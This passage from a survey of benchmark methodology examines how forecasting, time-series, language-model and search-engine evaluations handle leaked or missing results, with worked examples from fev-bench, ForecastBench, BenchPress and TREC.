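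The individual results in *fev-bench*'s October 2025 table support this. They use a different error measure, WAPE, which is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the actual values. The two models have identical scores on the 28 filled tasks. On the other 72, Moirai-2.0 does better on 42 and Chronos-Bolt on 30, and Moirai-2.0's errors are about 2% lower on average. If the models were equally good and the tasks independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. Many tasks come from the same datasets, so the 72 results provide less evidence than 72 independent ones would.

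Moirai-2.0 is therefore about as good as Chronos-Bolt on data it reportedly had not trained on. We don't know whether that holds for the 28 leaked tasks, which are not a random sample. Nineteen of the 21 tasks that the benchmark took from an earlier collection, GIFT-Eval, are among the 28. These include road traffic, weather and electrical transformer data, so the 72 remaining tasks provide little evidence about some kinds of series.

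Moirai-2.0's place in the middle of the table is fairly safe, but its lead over Chronos-Bolt is not. If a version of Moirai-2.0 without the leaked training data had a win rate on the 28 tasks 1.5 points below Chronos-Bolt's, then by the formula its overall rate would fall by 0.28 × 1.5, or 0.42 points, enough to put it behind Chronos-Bolt. It would overtake TabPFN-TS, the next model up, only if its rate on those tasks were about eight points above Chronos-Bolt's. It would fall below TFT, the model just under Chronos-Bolt, only if its rate on them were 57 points below Chronos-Bolt's.

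### The incentive to declare or hide leakage

Under the leakage rule, a developer gains by declaring leakage on any task where its model scores worse than Chronos-Bolt. Sundial wins 48.0% of its comparisons, 19 points less than Chronos-Bolt. If its developers declared 28 typical tasks, as Moirai-2.0's did, its win rate would rise by about 5 points to 53%, and it would overtake TFT. A useless pretrained model would get Chronos-Bolt's 67% if its developers declared all 100 tasks. The leaderboard would show its leakage as 100%, so few readers would be fooled, but a smaller number of convenient declarations would be harder to spot.

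There is little sign of this so far. Sundial is the only pretrained model with a lower win rate than Chronos-Bolt, and it has just one declared task. The developers could close the loophole by giving each leaked task either the model's own score or Chronos-Bolt's, whichever is worse. Training on the test data should normally improve a model's score, so if the score is still worse than Chronos-Bolt's, there is little reason to replace it with a better one.

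Developers of strong models have the opposite incentive, to hide overlap. TiRex, which wins 83.3% of its comparisons, loses about 0.16 points on average for each declared task. Hiding the overlap would avoid that loss, and the leaked score might also be inflated. Meyer and colleagues cite research in which leakage improved test scores by more than 50%.

Overlap between training and test data is also hard to detect. Meyer and colleagues found no sign that any of the 22 models' developers had tested a model on its own training data. But one model's training set was often another's test set, and the same data appeared under several names. One electricity dataset is called "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014", "Electricity" and "ECL" in different places, and one collection contains part of a different electricity dataset with every value divided by 1,000. To check a model's training data, an outsider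 may have to read the paper, its appendix and the source code.

Even an honest developer can leave overlap undeclared, because the rule only covers data at the same frequency. According to Meyer and colleagues, the training data for the original Chronos model includes solar-power data from across the United States, recorded every five minutes and every hour. GIFT-Eval contains the Alabama portion at other frequencies, including the daily and weekly versions that fev-bench uses. Under fev-bench's rule, the developer of a model trained only on the five-minute data would not have to declare any overlap on those two tasks. The developers of TiRex and Toto left the solar data out of training as a precaution.

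Declaring leakage can also put a model at a disadvantage outside the leaderboard. *TS-ICL* (Le Naour, Nabil and Petralia, 2026) presents a new forecasting model and compares it with others on fev-bench. It leaves Moirai-2.0 and TimesFM-2.5 out of the main comparison because of their reported leakage, 28% and 10% respectively. A model with the same overlap would have stayed in the comparison if its developer had not disclosed it.

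A developer can avoid the choice by training a model without the benchmark's datasets. In *TiRex-2*, Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026) introduce a successor to TiRex. They trained a separate version for each benchmark, leaving out any datasets that overlapped with it. NX-AI, the company behind the model, has released *TiRex-2-fevbench*, the version trained without fev-bench's datasets. All 100 of its results can therefore be its own, with none from Chronos-Bolt. However, the scores belong to that version, not to the official TiRex-2, which was trained on different data. Training a second model also adds to the cost, so smaller teams may not be able to do it.

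The forecasting researcher Rob Hyndman doubts that public leaderboards can solve the problem. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, he advises users to test models on their own data by forecasting from successive past dates and comparing the forecasts with what happened next. A company's private sales records are unlikely to be in any model's training set, so testing on them should produce no contaminated results to replace. But such a test only shows which model suits that company, and outsiders can't check it.

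## ForecastBench: filling missing forecasts and scoring against the market price

Another way to keep test data out of training is to ask about events that have not happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with ForecastBench, which asks language models and people for the probabilities of such events. No model can have trained on the answers, so there are no leaked results to replace. But models still fail to return some forecasts, and on many questions the institute originally filled these gaps with the forecast of a human crowd, such as the price on a prediction market.

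That price is a much stronger reference than TabArena's random forest or fev-bench's Chronos-Bolt, because it is more accurate than almost every entrant. It also affects entrants who answer every question, because most of them see a recent price before they forecast and the benchmark measures their accuracy relative to the market's.

### Questions and scores

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of question. Market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where many people have already estimated the probability. Dataset questions come from templates applied to public data, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given month than its recent average. Nobody trades on these, so they have no crowd forecast.

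A new round opens every two weeks, and entrants have 24 hours to answer. In 2024 a round had 1,000 questions, a number chosen to make answering by hand impractical. *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, 2025), a guide for entrants, gives the current number as 500, half of them market questions and half dataset questions. The two kinds have equal weight in the overall score.

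The basic measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

### Filling gaps with the crowd's forecast

Karger and colleagues required models to answer every question and treated a missing forecast as a model error. On market questions, they filled the gap with the crowd's forecast from the day the answers were due. On dataset questions, they used 0.5, the forecast of someone with no information.

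ForecastBench defends filling missing forecasts with the market price, which some readers may find too generous, on the grounds that anyone can look up the price. If a missing forecast counted as 0.5, a team could gain an advantage by copying prices from the websites whenever its model failed. Giving every team the price removes that advantage, but it also rewards a team for leaving a question blank if its own forecast would have been worse than the market price.

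Suppose a forecaster's Brier score on market questions is 0.12 and the crowd's is 0.08. The forecaster skips a random 30% of the questions.

| Treatment of the skipped 30% | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster answers them after all | – | 0.120 |
| Crowd's forecast | 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.08 | 0.108 |
| Forecast of 0.5 | 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.25 | 0.159 |

With the crowd's forecasts, skipping improves the score on market questions by 0.012. These questions have half the weight, so the overall score improves by 0.006. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) estimated that the best language models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, improving by 0.006 would take more than four months. Skipping would improve the score more if the forecaster skipped the questions it found hardest, as in the imaging contests.

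The 2024 design favored the crowd's forecast even more on unresolved market questions, because it filled gaps with the crowd's forecast and then used a later crowd forecast to score the answers. Until a question resolved, ForecastBench scored each forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast of the previous day. Suppose the crowd's forecast was 30% on the due date and is 33% now. A model that left the question blank is assigned 30% and gets an error of 0.03², or 0.0009. A model that said 50% gets 0.17², or 0.0289, even if the event later happens. Karger and colleagues considered the crowd's forecast a good estimate of the outcome because crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date nears. Once the real outcome was known, it replaced the estimate.

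Filling in missing forecasts probably changed little at the top of the leaderboard, because the best models returned valid forecasts on all questions, according to the 2024 paper.

It is unclear whether the 2024 market rule still applies. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, August 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's code and data, reports that ForecastBench fills missing forecasts with 0.5 and lists only models with at least 95% coverage. But it also found that an entry called the Imputed Forecaster has the due-date market price on every resolved market question, which is what the 2024 rule would produce. Both findings could be right if 0.5 applies only to dataset questions. Neither the institute's 2025 account of its new ranking method nor the guide for entrants mentions missing forecasts.

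The coverage requirement makes the choice of filling rule matter much less. If the forecaster in the example skips only 5% of the market questions, it scores 0.118 when the gaps are filled with the crowd's forecasts and 0.127 when they are filled with 0.5, compared with 0.120 if it answers everything.

### The market's error as the zero point

Entrants join at different times and answer different questions, so their raw Brier scores aren't comparable. The institute therefore adjusts each score for the difficulty of the questions. On market questions in the tournament leaderboard, where entrants may use any tools, it measures difficulty by the market's own error. In the form given by *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark, the score on each question is

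adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score + average market Brier score

The last term is the same for every question and only shifts the scale. If the market price is 80% and the event happens, the market's Brier score is 0.04. A forecaster who said 70% scores 0.09, which is 0.05 worse than the market. Someone who submitted the market price would get the same Brier score as the market on every question.

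Subtracting the market's error affects the ranking only when forecasters answered different questions. If they all answered the same questions, the subtraction changes their averages by the same amount, so it doesn't in itself favor forecasters who stay close to the price. Vaticinus Research (2026) proved this in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* and confirmed it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench data.

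In that case, the adjustment slightly favors forecasters with many questions that were hard for the market over equally skilled forecasters with easier ones. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score is 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's is only about 0.067 higher, so the adjustment overcorrects for hard questions.

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has converted the adjusted scores to a scale on which higher is better. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the Brier Index as

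100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On the index, perfect forecasts score 100, and always saying 50% scores 50. In August 2026, the market's average Brier score was 0.0769, so a forecaster who submitted the due-date price every time would score 100 × (1 − √0.0769), or about 72.3.

Entrants see an older price, which the institute records when it draws up the questions, ten days before the forecasts are due. On questions where both prices are known, the older one has a Brier score 0.0076 higher. Adding that to 0.0769 and converting the result gives a score of 70.93 for copying the price in the prompt.

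### How much entrants add to the price

The institute reported the first sign of copying. Bastani and colleagues found that forecasts from GPT-4.5, then the best language model on market questions, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. The researchers called this a shortcut that reveals little about a model's abilities.

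ForecastBench runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price, which shows how much of their score comes from the price. Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts from 30 runs, and including the price improved the score in 29 of the runs.

| Forecasts on market questions | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| Benchmark's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
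| Benchmark's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price in the prompt, unchanged | 70.9 |
| The price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Median superforecaster forecast | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, these models did little better than always forecasting 50%. Having the price raised their scores by more than 16 points, but they would have scored higher by submitting it unchanged. A reader who saw only the score of 68.1 might mistake it for evidence of forecasting skill.

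The table also shows that under the 2024 filling rule, a model that left every market question blank would receive the due-date price for each one and score 72.3. Of the 273 entries on the August leaderboard, 239 scored no higher. If the leaderboard had no coverage requirement, a model could therefore outrank most of its competitors on market questions without forecasting any of them.

Dominus also tested whether individual entries differed from the market by more than chance would explain, using the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions and excluding filled forecasts. For each entry, Dominus redrew the questions at random 2,000 times and recomputed the average difference from the market each time. With so many tests, some entries would seem to beat the market by luck, so Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction,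 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none significantly better.

Dominus overstates the result by describing the 442 as losing to the price they were shown. The test uses the adjusted score, whose zero point is the due-date price, which is more recent and more accurate. Some of the 442 might not be significantly worse than the older price, and a few entries might beat it. On the leaderboard, 239 entries score at or below the due-date price, but only 204 score at or below the price in the prompt.

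Before the correction, two entries beat the market: Cassi AI's system and the superforecaster median. Dominus argues that we can accept both results without the correction because other people had singled out these entries before the analysis. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison group from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which attracted attention because it had done well on the same leaderboard. The best of hundreds of entries probably owes its position partly to luck.

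A forecast can also be less accurate than the market price and still contain information missing from it. Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, tested for this by predicting outcomes from the market price alone and then from the price and a model's forecast together. Across 25 rounds from 2024 to 2026, adding the forecasts of leading language models improved the fit by about 0.001 nats (a unit of log-likelihood), equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1%. The improvement did not grow as newer models arrived.

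On the same test, the superforecasters scored about 0.09 nats, or roughly 9%. That figure comes from a single round in which 23 people had answered enough market questions to be included, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The near-zero result is for models that ForecastBench ran itself. Systems from outside teams, which can search for information, did somewhat better, but Vaticinus Research calls that evidence fragile.

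### The dispute over parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people who did consistently well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Cassi's system was the best of these, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. It was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute gives these questions particular weight because they often require judgement about one-off events, while dataset questions favor systems that can look up a lot of data.

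The institute's test gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's overall score. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, since a test with too little data can miss a real difference.

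The institute listed similar caveats. It had last collected superforecasts in 2024 and warned that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable with time. Because the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, it considered the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. It also said the scores could change as more questions resolved.

Good Judgment replied eight days later with *Not So Fast*. The company sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, companies and nonprofits, so it has a commercial interest in those predictions beating AI's. *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing improving systems with a single snapshot of superforecasters' performance from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and with little chance to update, although research has found they do better in teams. The reply also said the institute had not examined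 whether the leading systems were just repackaging market prices.

The age of the snapshot matters because no AI system in the comparison answered the superforecasters' questions. On market questions, the AI systems and the superforecasters can be compared only by how each scored against the market price. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions and the market had 0.1003, a margin of 0.0173. Cassi beat the market by 0.0220 on later questions. Cassi ranks higher because its margin is larger, although the two margins come from different questions and different years.

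This comparison assumes that beating the market by a given amount was equally hard in both periods. The market's average error was lower on the full pool of questions than on the superforecasters' 57. The adjustment treats this as a difference in the questions, but the markets may also have become more accurate. In that case, Cassi's margin understates its skill relative to the superforecasters, because a more accurate market is harder to beat. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters' mix of confident and uncertain market prices had helped them, and found that correcting for it changed their margin by only 0.0006. The small number of questions is a bigger problem, as the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' margin runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354.

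Copying alone can't explain Cassi's score of 76.6, because copying the market price in the prompt scores 70.9 and copying a live price scores 72.3. Cassi could have started from the price and improved on it, but so could the superforecasters, whose question set also included the price. Some of them discussed it in their written explanations. Copying is harder to rule out for other leading systems. One anonymous entry in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. That doesn't prove copying, because about half the questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where independent forecasters would often agree.

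Comparing the published scores across dates can also mislead readers. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cited the superforecasters' lead over the best AI system on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. The market's average error, which the formula adds to everyone's score, had risen by 37% as more questions resolved, and this lowered every index score, including the score for copying the market. The increase did not put Cassi ahead, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged.

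People and AI systems can be compared without a market price to connect them if they answer the same questions at the same time. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest of this kind. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals finished above every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Good Judgment cited the contest's results as evidence that professionals were still well ahead, but the latest results don't support that. These professionals aren't the institute's superforecasters, but the result makes rough parity more plausible than the ForecastBench comparison does alone.

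The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to replace the old snapshot. Good Judgment has argued that repeating the same design would only produce a newer snapshot, because the superforecasters would again have little opportunity to work together or update their forecasts.

### Missing forecasts in other contests

Metaculus handles gaps with a different reference. Its peer score compares a forecaster's logarithmic score with the average of the other participants' scores on the same question, so zero means matching that average. Tournaments add up these scores, and a skipped question adds zero, which has the same effect as filling the gap with an average performance. Answering is therefore worthwhile for anyone who expects to beat the other participants, whereas under ForecastBench's 2024 rule it was worthwhile only for those who expected to beat the market.

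The institute considered peer scores before choosing its own adjustment. It simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew and checked how well each method ranked them. According to Dominus, rankings by difficulty-adjusted Brier score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores.

Epidemic forecasting hubs collect regular predictions of cases or deaths for many places, but there are gaps because some teams cover only a few places or join late. *Handling missing forecasts*, a guide to evaluating such predictions in the programming language R, recommends first checking which targets each model covers. Evaluators can then limit the comparison to shared targets or fill the gaps.

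The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub set shared targets but didn't require every team to forecast the same ones. It compared each pair of models on the targets both had forecast, took the ratio of their average errors, and combined each model's ratios into one score. This method used no substitute forecasts, but a model that predicted only quiet weeks still had no results for the surges.

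## Language model leaderboards: predicting scores for tests that were not run

TabArena, fev-bench and ForecastBench each fill gaps from a single source, respectively a random forest, Chronos-Bolt and a market price. For language models, evaluators can instead predict a missing score from the rest of the table, using the model's results on other benchmarks and other models' results on the benchmark in question. The reference is then a blend of many models. The best methods are typically off by less than five points, but their errors are much larger for models that resemble no others.

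### Why the table is getting emptier

The table of published scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled was 7.6% full in May 2026 and 4.3% full in August, when it held 8,713 scores for 283 models on 712 benchmarks. Developers test newer models on different benchmarks than older models, so each new benchmark adds a mostly blank column.

Developers and researchers also choose which results to publish. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applied a standard correction for selective reporting to results from Papers with Code, a site that collected scores from research papers. The correction needs a factor that affects whether a result gets published but not the result itself, such as a page limit. No such factor was available, and 8 of the 13 estimates failed. The direction of the bias was also inconsistent, with reported results looking too good in one image-recognition comparison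 and too bad in machine translation.

Selective reporting limits every method below, because they all learn from published scores. If developers withhold their worst results, predictions of the withheld scores will tend to be too high.

Leaving the gaps empty can also skew a ranking, even when the table is nearly complete. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks 18 models by how repetitive their writing is, lacked only 1.15% of its outputs and averaged the rest. But the gaps were concentrated in three models, one of which had no outputs for 6 of the 27 workplace-chat scenarios. Rescoring on only the scenarios that every model completed moved seven models in the middle of the ranking, though each stayed within its published margin of uncertainty.

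### Six ways to predict a score

Zeng and Papailiopoulos first put all the benchmarks on a common scale. They convert each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100. They then subtract the benchmark's average and divide by its standard deviation. The result, called the model's standing here, is how many standard deviations the model is above or below the benchmark's average. Each method predicts a standing and converts it back to a score.

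The simplest substitute for a missing score is the benchmark mean, which gives every untested model a standing of zero, the average. This underrates strong models and overrates weak ones.

The adjusted mean fills in a missing score using the model's average standing on the benchmarks it has taken. A model that is usually one standard deviation above average gets a score one standard deviation above average on the missing test. This makes it look more like a model of the same overall strength that is equally strong on every benchmark.

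The nearest-models method estimates a model's missing benchmark result by averaging the results of the models whose standings are closest to its own on the benchmarks they share. This pulls the model towards those most like it.

The nearest-benchmarks method instead finds the tests whose results correlate best with those of the missing test, and averages the model's own standings on them. The estimate is therefore biased towards the model's results on related tests, and misses anything unusual about how the model would perform on the missing one.

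Regression fits a straight line that predicts one benchmark from another, using the models with scores on both, and then averages the predictions from several such lines. When both benchmarks are standardized, the slope of the line equals their correlation. If the correlation is 0.8, a model two standard deviations above average on one test is predicted to be 1.6 above average on the other. Predicted scores are therefore closer to the average than the scores they are based on, especially when the benchmarks are less closely related. A second version predicts one model's scores from another's, which moves a model's predicted scores towards those of models whose results rise and fall with its own.

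Low-rank factorization gives each model two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and each benchmark two numbers, b₁ and b₂. The prediction is

predicted standing = model's average standing + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

A program searches for the numbers that best reproduce the known scores, with a penalty for large values. Without the two products, the formula is the adjusted mean. The products allow for a model doing better on some kinds of test than on others, but only in patterns that many models share. The penalty pulls the prediction towards the adjusted mean.

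Zeng and Papailiopoulos use two numbers because that gave the smallest errors on hidden scores. They also found that two factors explain over 90% of the variation among models in complete parts of the table. This is weaker evidence because those parts are small. One covers 42 models and four benchmarks, and another covers six models and 13 benchmarks.

To compare the methods, they repeatedly hid some of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest.

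| Method | Pulls a model towards | Median error, as % of true score | Hidden scores predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark mean | The average model | 15.6% | 100% |
| Adjusted mean | An all-rounder of equal strength | 11.8% | 100% |
| Nearest benchmarks | Its own results on related tests | 11.2% | 100% |
| Nearest models | The models most like it | 9.4% | 100% |
| Regression between benchmarks | The average model, by an amount that depends on the correlation | 8.0% | 79% |
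| Regression between models | Models with similar ups and downs | 7.8% | 72% |
| Low-rank factorization | A profile that two shared factors can describe | 7.8% | 100% |

The median error was 10.0 points for the benchmark mean and 4.6 points for low-rank factorization. The regressions look as accurate as low-rank factorization, but they leave a cell blank when there is too little shared data, and those cells are probably harder to predict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore chose low-rank factorization for their tool, BenchPress. Its median error on the August table was 4.4 points.

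They also had a language model, GPT-5.5, predict the hidden scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points when they concealed the names of the models and benchmarks, and 3.5 when they showed them. With the names, GPT-5.5 could use outside information about each model, possibly including the hidden score itself, so a leaderboard filled with those predictions would partly rank models by reputation.

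Predicted scores are also a poor basis for further predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried an older forecasting method that needs nearly complete data, so they first filled in the whole table. The method's median error was 12.2 points, worse than using the benchmark mean. When they gave it only the eight best-covered benchmarks, which had far fewer gaps, the error was 5.9 points.

### How well the predictions preserve rankings

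To test rankings on a single benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked every pair of models in which at least one score was predicted. BenchPress put 83.8% of these pairs in the right order (a Kendall's tau of about 0.68). When the true scores were at least five points apart, it got 92.1% right.

The top of the ranking is less reliable. Only 72.4% of the models that belonged in the top tenth of a benchmark were predicted to be there. An average over many benchmarks may be more accurate because errors in opposite directions cancel, but they don't cancel for a model whose predictions are all too high or all too low.

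### How a small typical error can misplace an unusual model

Suppose model X scores 90 on three benchmarks and has no results on two others, where the average model scores 60. Filling both gaps with 60 gives X an average of (3 × 90 + 2 × 60)/5, or 78. If X would have scored 75 on both, its true average is 84, and a rival that averaged 80 on all five benchmarks is wrongly ranked above it.

The adjusted mean fixes this. Suppose the average model scores 70 on the first three benchmarks and the standard deviation is ten points on all five. If we leave out the logarithms, X is two standard deviations above average, so its predicted score on each missing test is 80. That raises its average to 86, above the rival's.

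Model Y, a specialist, has the same three scores of 90 but would score only 50 on the other two tests, for a true average of 74. Both methods treat Y the same as X because their known scores are identical.

| Method | Score filled in | Reported average | Error for X (true average 84) | Error for Y (true average 74) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark mean | 60 | 78 | −6 | +4 |
| Adjusted mean | 80 | 86 | +2 | +12 |

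The benchmark mean wrongly ranks X below the rival, and the adjusted mean wrongly ranks Y above it. In a table with many models like X and one like Y, the adjusted mean would have a median error of five points on the missing scores, about the same as BenchPress, but would overestimate Y's missing scores by 30 points.

The real table has models like Y. BenchPress's typical error varied about 40-fold across models. For the median model it was 7.6% of the true score, but for 10 of the 84 models it exceeded 15%. Predictions got worse when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every model whose results correlated at 0.95 or more with those of the model being predicted. Removing models from the same company had no clear effect, so accuracy depends on whether the table includes a model with similar results, whoever made it.

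Scores are harder to predict for new models because the table contains no later models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this on 27 models, using only data on earlier releases and a few of each new model's own scores. They report a median error of 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures are too low because they count each known score as a prediction with zero error. Grok 3 Beta, for example, has 21 scores in the table. When ten are known, ten of the 21 errors are zero, so the reported median of 0.5 points is the smallest of the 11 real errors, and the other ten could be much larger.

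Zeng and Papailiopoulos's tool gives a range around each predicted score. The ranges meant to contain the true score 90% of the time are about 27 points wide, so a model with a predicted score of 70 could easily have a true score of 60 or 80. The tool also estimates which predictions are safest, and the median error was 1.8 points for the fifth it rated safest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say the predictions are unreliable for a model without close neighbors. An evaluator who wants to rank such a model still has to run the tests.

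### Filling in ranks instead of scores

In 2023, Himmi and colleagues proposed filling gaps with ranks. They extended the Borda count, which combines complete rankings on several tasks into one overall ranking, to tables with gaps.

Their method considers every complete ranking that agrees with the known results. Suppose system A beat system B on a task that system C did not take. C could rank first, second or third. It beats A in one of these three rankings and B in two, so it gets 1/3 of a win against A and 2/3 of a win against B. The method adds up these fractions over all tasks and sorts the systems by their totals. A formula gives the fractions directly, without listing every possible ranking.

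C gets one win from two comparisons, or exactly half. This holds for any number of systems, because the method treats every position for the missing system as equally likely. Like the benchmark mean, the method therefore pulls missing results towards the middle of the ranking and can misplace a strong model. Suppose one of ten models would come first on all five tasks but skips two, and a rival would always come second. The stronger model wins all its comparisons on three tasks and gets half on the other two, for an overall win rate of 80%. The rival's win rate is about 93%, so it takes first place.

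Himmi and colleagues tested their method by randomly deleting results from four collections of language tasks (GLUE, SuperGLUE, XTREME and GEM) and measuring how well the new ranking agreed with the one from all the data. With 5% to 40% of the results deleted, Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement, was more than 0.1 higher for their method than for averaging the remaining scores. The two methods ranked the same system first in only 10% of the trials on GLUE and 52% on GEM.

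The test measures stability, since it compares each method's ranking with the same method's ranking on the full data. A method that always listed the systems alphabetically would get a perfect tau of 1. The test also doesn't include predicted scores, so it can't show whether filling in ranks works better than predicting scores with a tool like BenchPress.

Bradley–Terry ratings need no substitute results, because they use only the comparisons that took place. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) tested them on programs that recommend products or films. As more results went missing, rankings based on means or sums quickly became less consistent, while Bradley–Terry rankings hardly changed. However, these ratings assume that a system is equally strong on every task. If models X and Y had each beaten every opponent on their three benchmarks, both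 would rank above the rival, which is right for X but wrong for Y.

Rank-based methods offer less benefit when no results are missing. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) used a small sample of each benchmark's questions to predict how models would rank on the whole benchmark. When every model's answers were available, Plackett–Luce, a close relative of Bradley–Terry, did no better than a plain average.

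### Removing models at random

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, ran a similar deletion test on a ranking of benchmarks. They rated 158 benchmarks on how well they separate models, how much room for improvement is left and how widely results are reported for capable models. The ratings depend on which of the 117 models have published results, so the researchers removed models at random and recalculated everything.

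| Models removed | Kendall's tau with the original ranking | Original top ten still in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.94 | 9.1 |
| 30% | 0.87 | 8.5 |
| 60% | 0.78 | 7.6 |

Removing 60% of the models moved benchmarks by an average of 26.5 places. If the two rankings contained the same benchmarks, that much movement would be inconsistent with their high agreement. Some benchmarks probably dropped out because they no longer had enough results, which moved the ones below them up.

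The index also penalizes models for gaps. To estimate a model's strength, Zhu and colleagues multiply its win rate by a factor that rises with the number of benchmarks it has taken, n, out of N:

(ln(1 + n) / ln(1 + N))^(1/4)

With N at 157, the factor is 0.83 for a model with 10 results and 0.95 for one with 60. A model that won every comparison on 10 benchmarks would therefore be rated 0.83, below the 0.85 for a model that won 90% of its comparisons on 60 benchmarks. The penalty makes sense as caution about sparse evidence, but it lowers the rating of any model with few results, however good the model is.

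Random deletion is a mild test for both models and benchmarks because it removes good and bad results equally often, which developers probably don't do when they choose what to publish. A harder test would delete each model's worst results first and check whether the ranking still held.

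## Search engine tests: letting a language model judge the unjudged documents

In tests of search systems, the missing results are usually judgments of single documents. A search system returns a ranked list of documents for each query, and its score depends on how many of the top documents are relevant. People have to judge relevance, and they can't read everything. One 2024 test used a collection of 113 million passages. Checking them all for a single query would take over 200 years at one passage a minute.

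### Pooling and holes

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation run by the US standards agency NIST, solves this by pooling. For each query, the organizers take the top documents from every participating system, often the first 10 or 20, and merge them into one pool. Human assessors judge only the pool, and every document outside it counts as irrelevant.

Pooling is fair to the participants because assessors have seen all their top documents. Problems arise when researchers use the same judgments to test a newer system. Any document it returns from outside the pool is a hole, and the system gets no credit for it.

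Suppose system A helped build the pool. Assessors judged all ten of its top documents and found six relevant, so it scores 60%. New system C also returns ten documents, but only five are in the pool. Four of those five are relevant, and so are three of the five that nobody judged. C's true score is 70%, but its measured score is 40% because unjudged documents count as irrelevant. A near-copy of A that returns the same ten documents in another order has no unjudged documents and keeps its 60%. This default therefore favours systems that resemble the ones that built the pool. Dropping the unjudged documents instead would make C's score too high, at four out of five, or 80%.

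In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested re-rankers, models that reorder the results of a simpler search. On the TREC queries from 2021, assessors had judged 97% of the top ten documents from RankLLaMA-7B, but only 76% of those from Rank1-7B, a newer model that writes out its reasoning before it scores a document. Rank1 scored lower, but Meng and colleagues think it is probably underrated, because many of its unjudged documents may be relevant.

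Counting unjudged documents as irrelevant does little harm if the pool of judged documents contains nearly all the relevant ones. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that the judgments for a query are complete enough if at most 40% of the judged documents are relevant. A higher share suggests that many relevant documents remain outside the pool.

### Two studies of filling holes with a model

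Evaluators can ask a language model to judge the unjudged documents instead of assuming they are irrelevant. Two studies from 2024 tested this and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024), in *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, started with three TREC collections that human assessors had judged. They deleted some of the relevant judgments at random, showed a model two human-judged examples of each grade, and had it restore the deleted judgments. They then ranked the participating systems by nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the list. The table shows Kendall's tau between this ranking and the original when they kept only 10% of the relevant judgments.

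| TREC collection | Holes filled by GPT-3.5 | Holes filled by Vicuña-7B | Holes counted as irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 2020 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 2021 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

GPT-3.5 almost restored the original ranking, and even Vicuña-7B, a small open model, did far better than the default.

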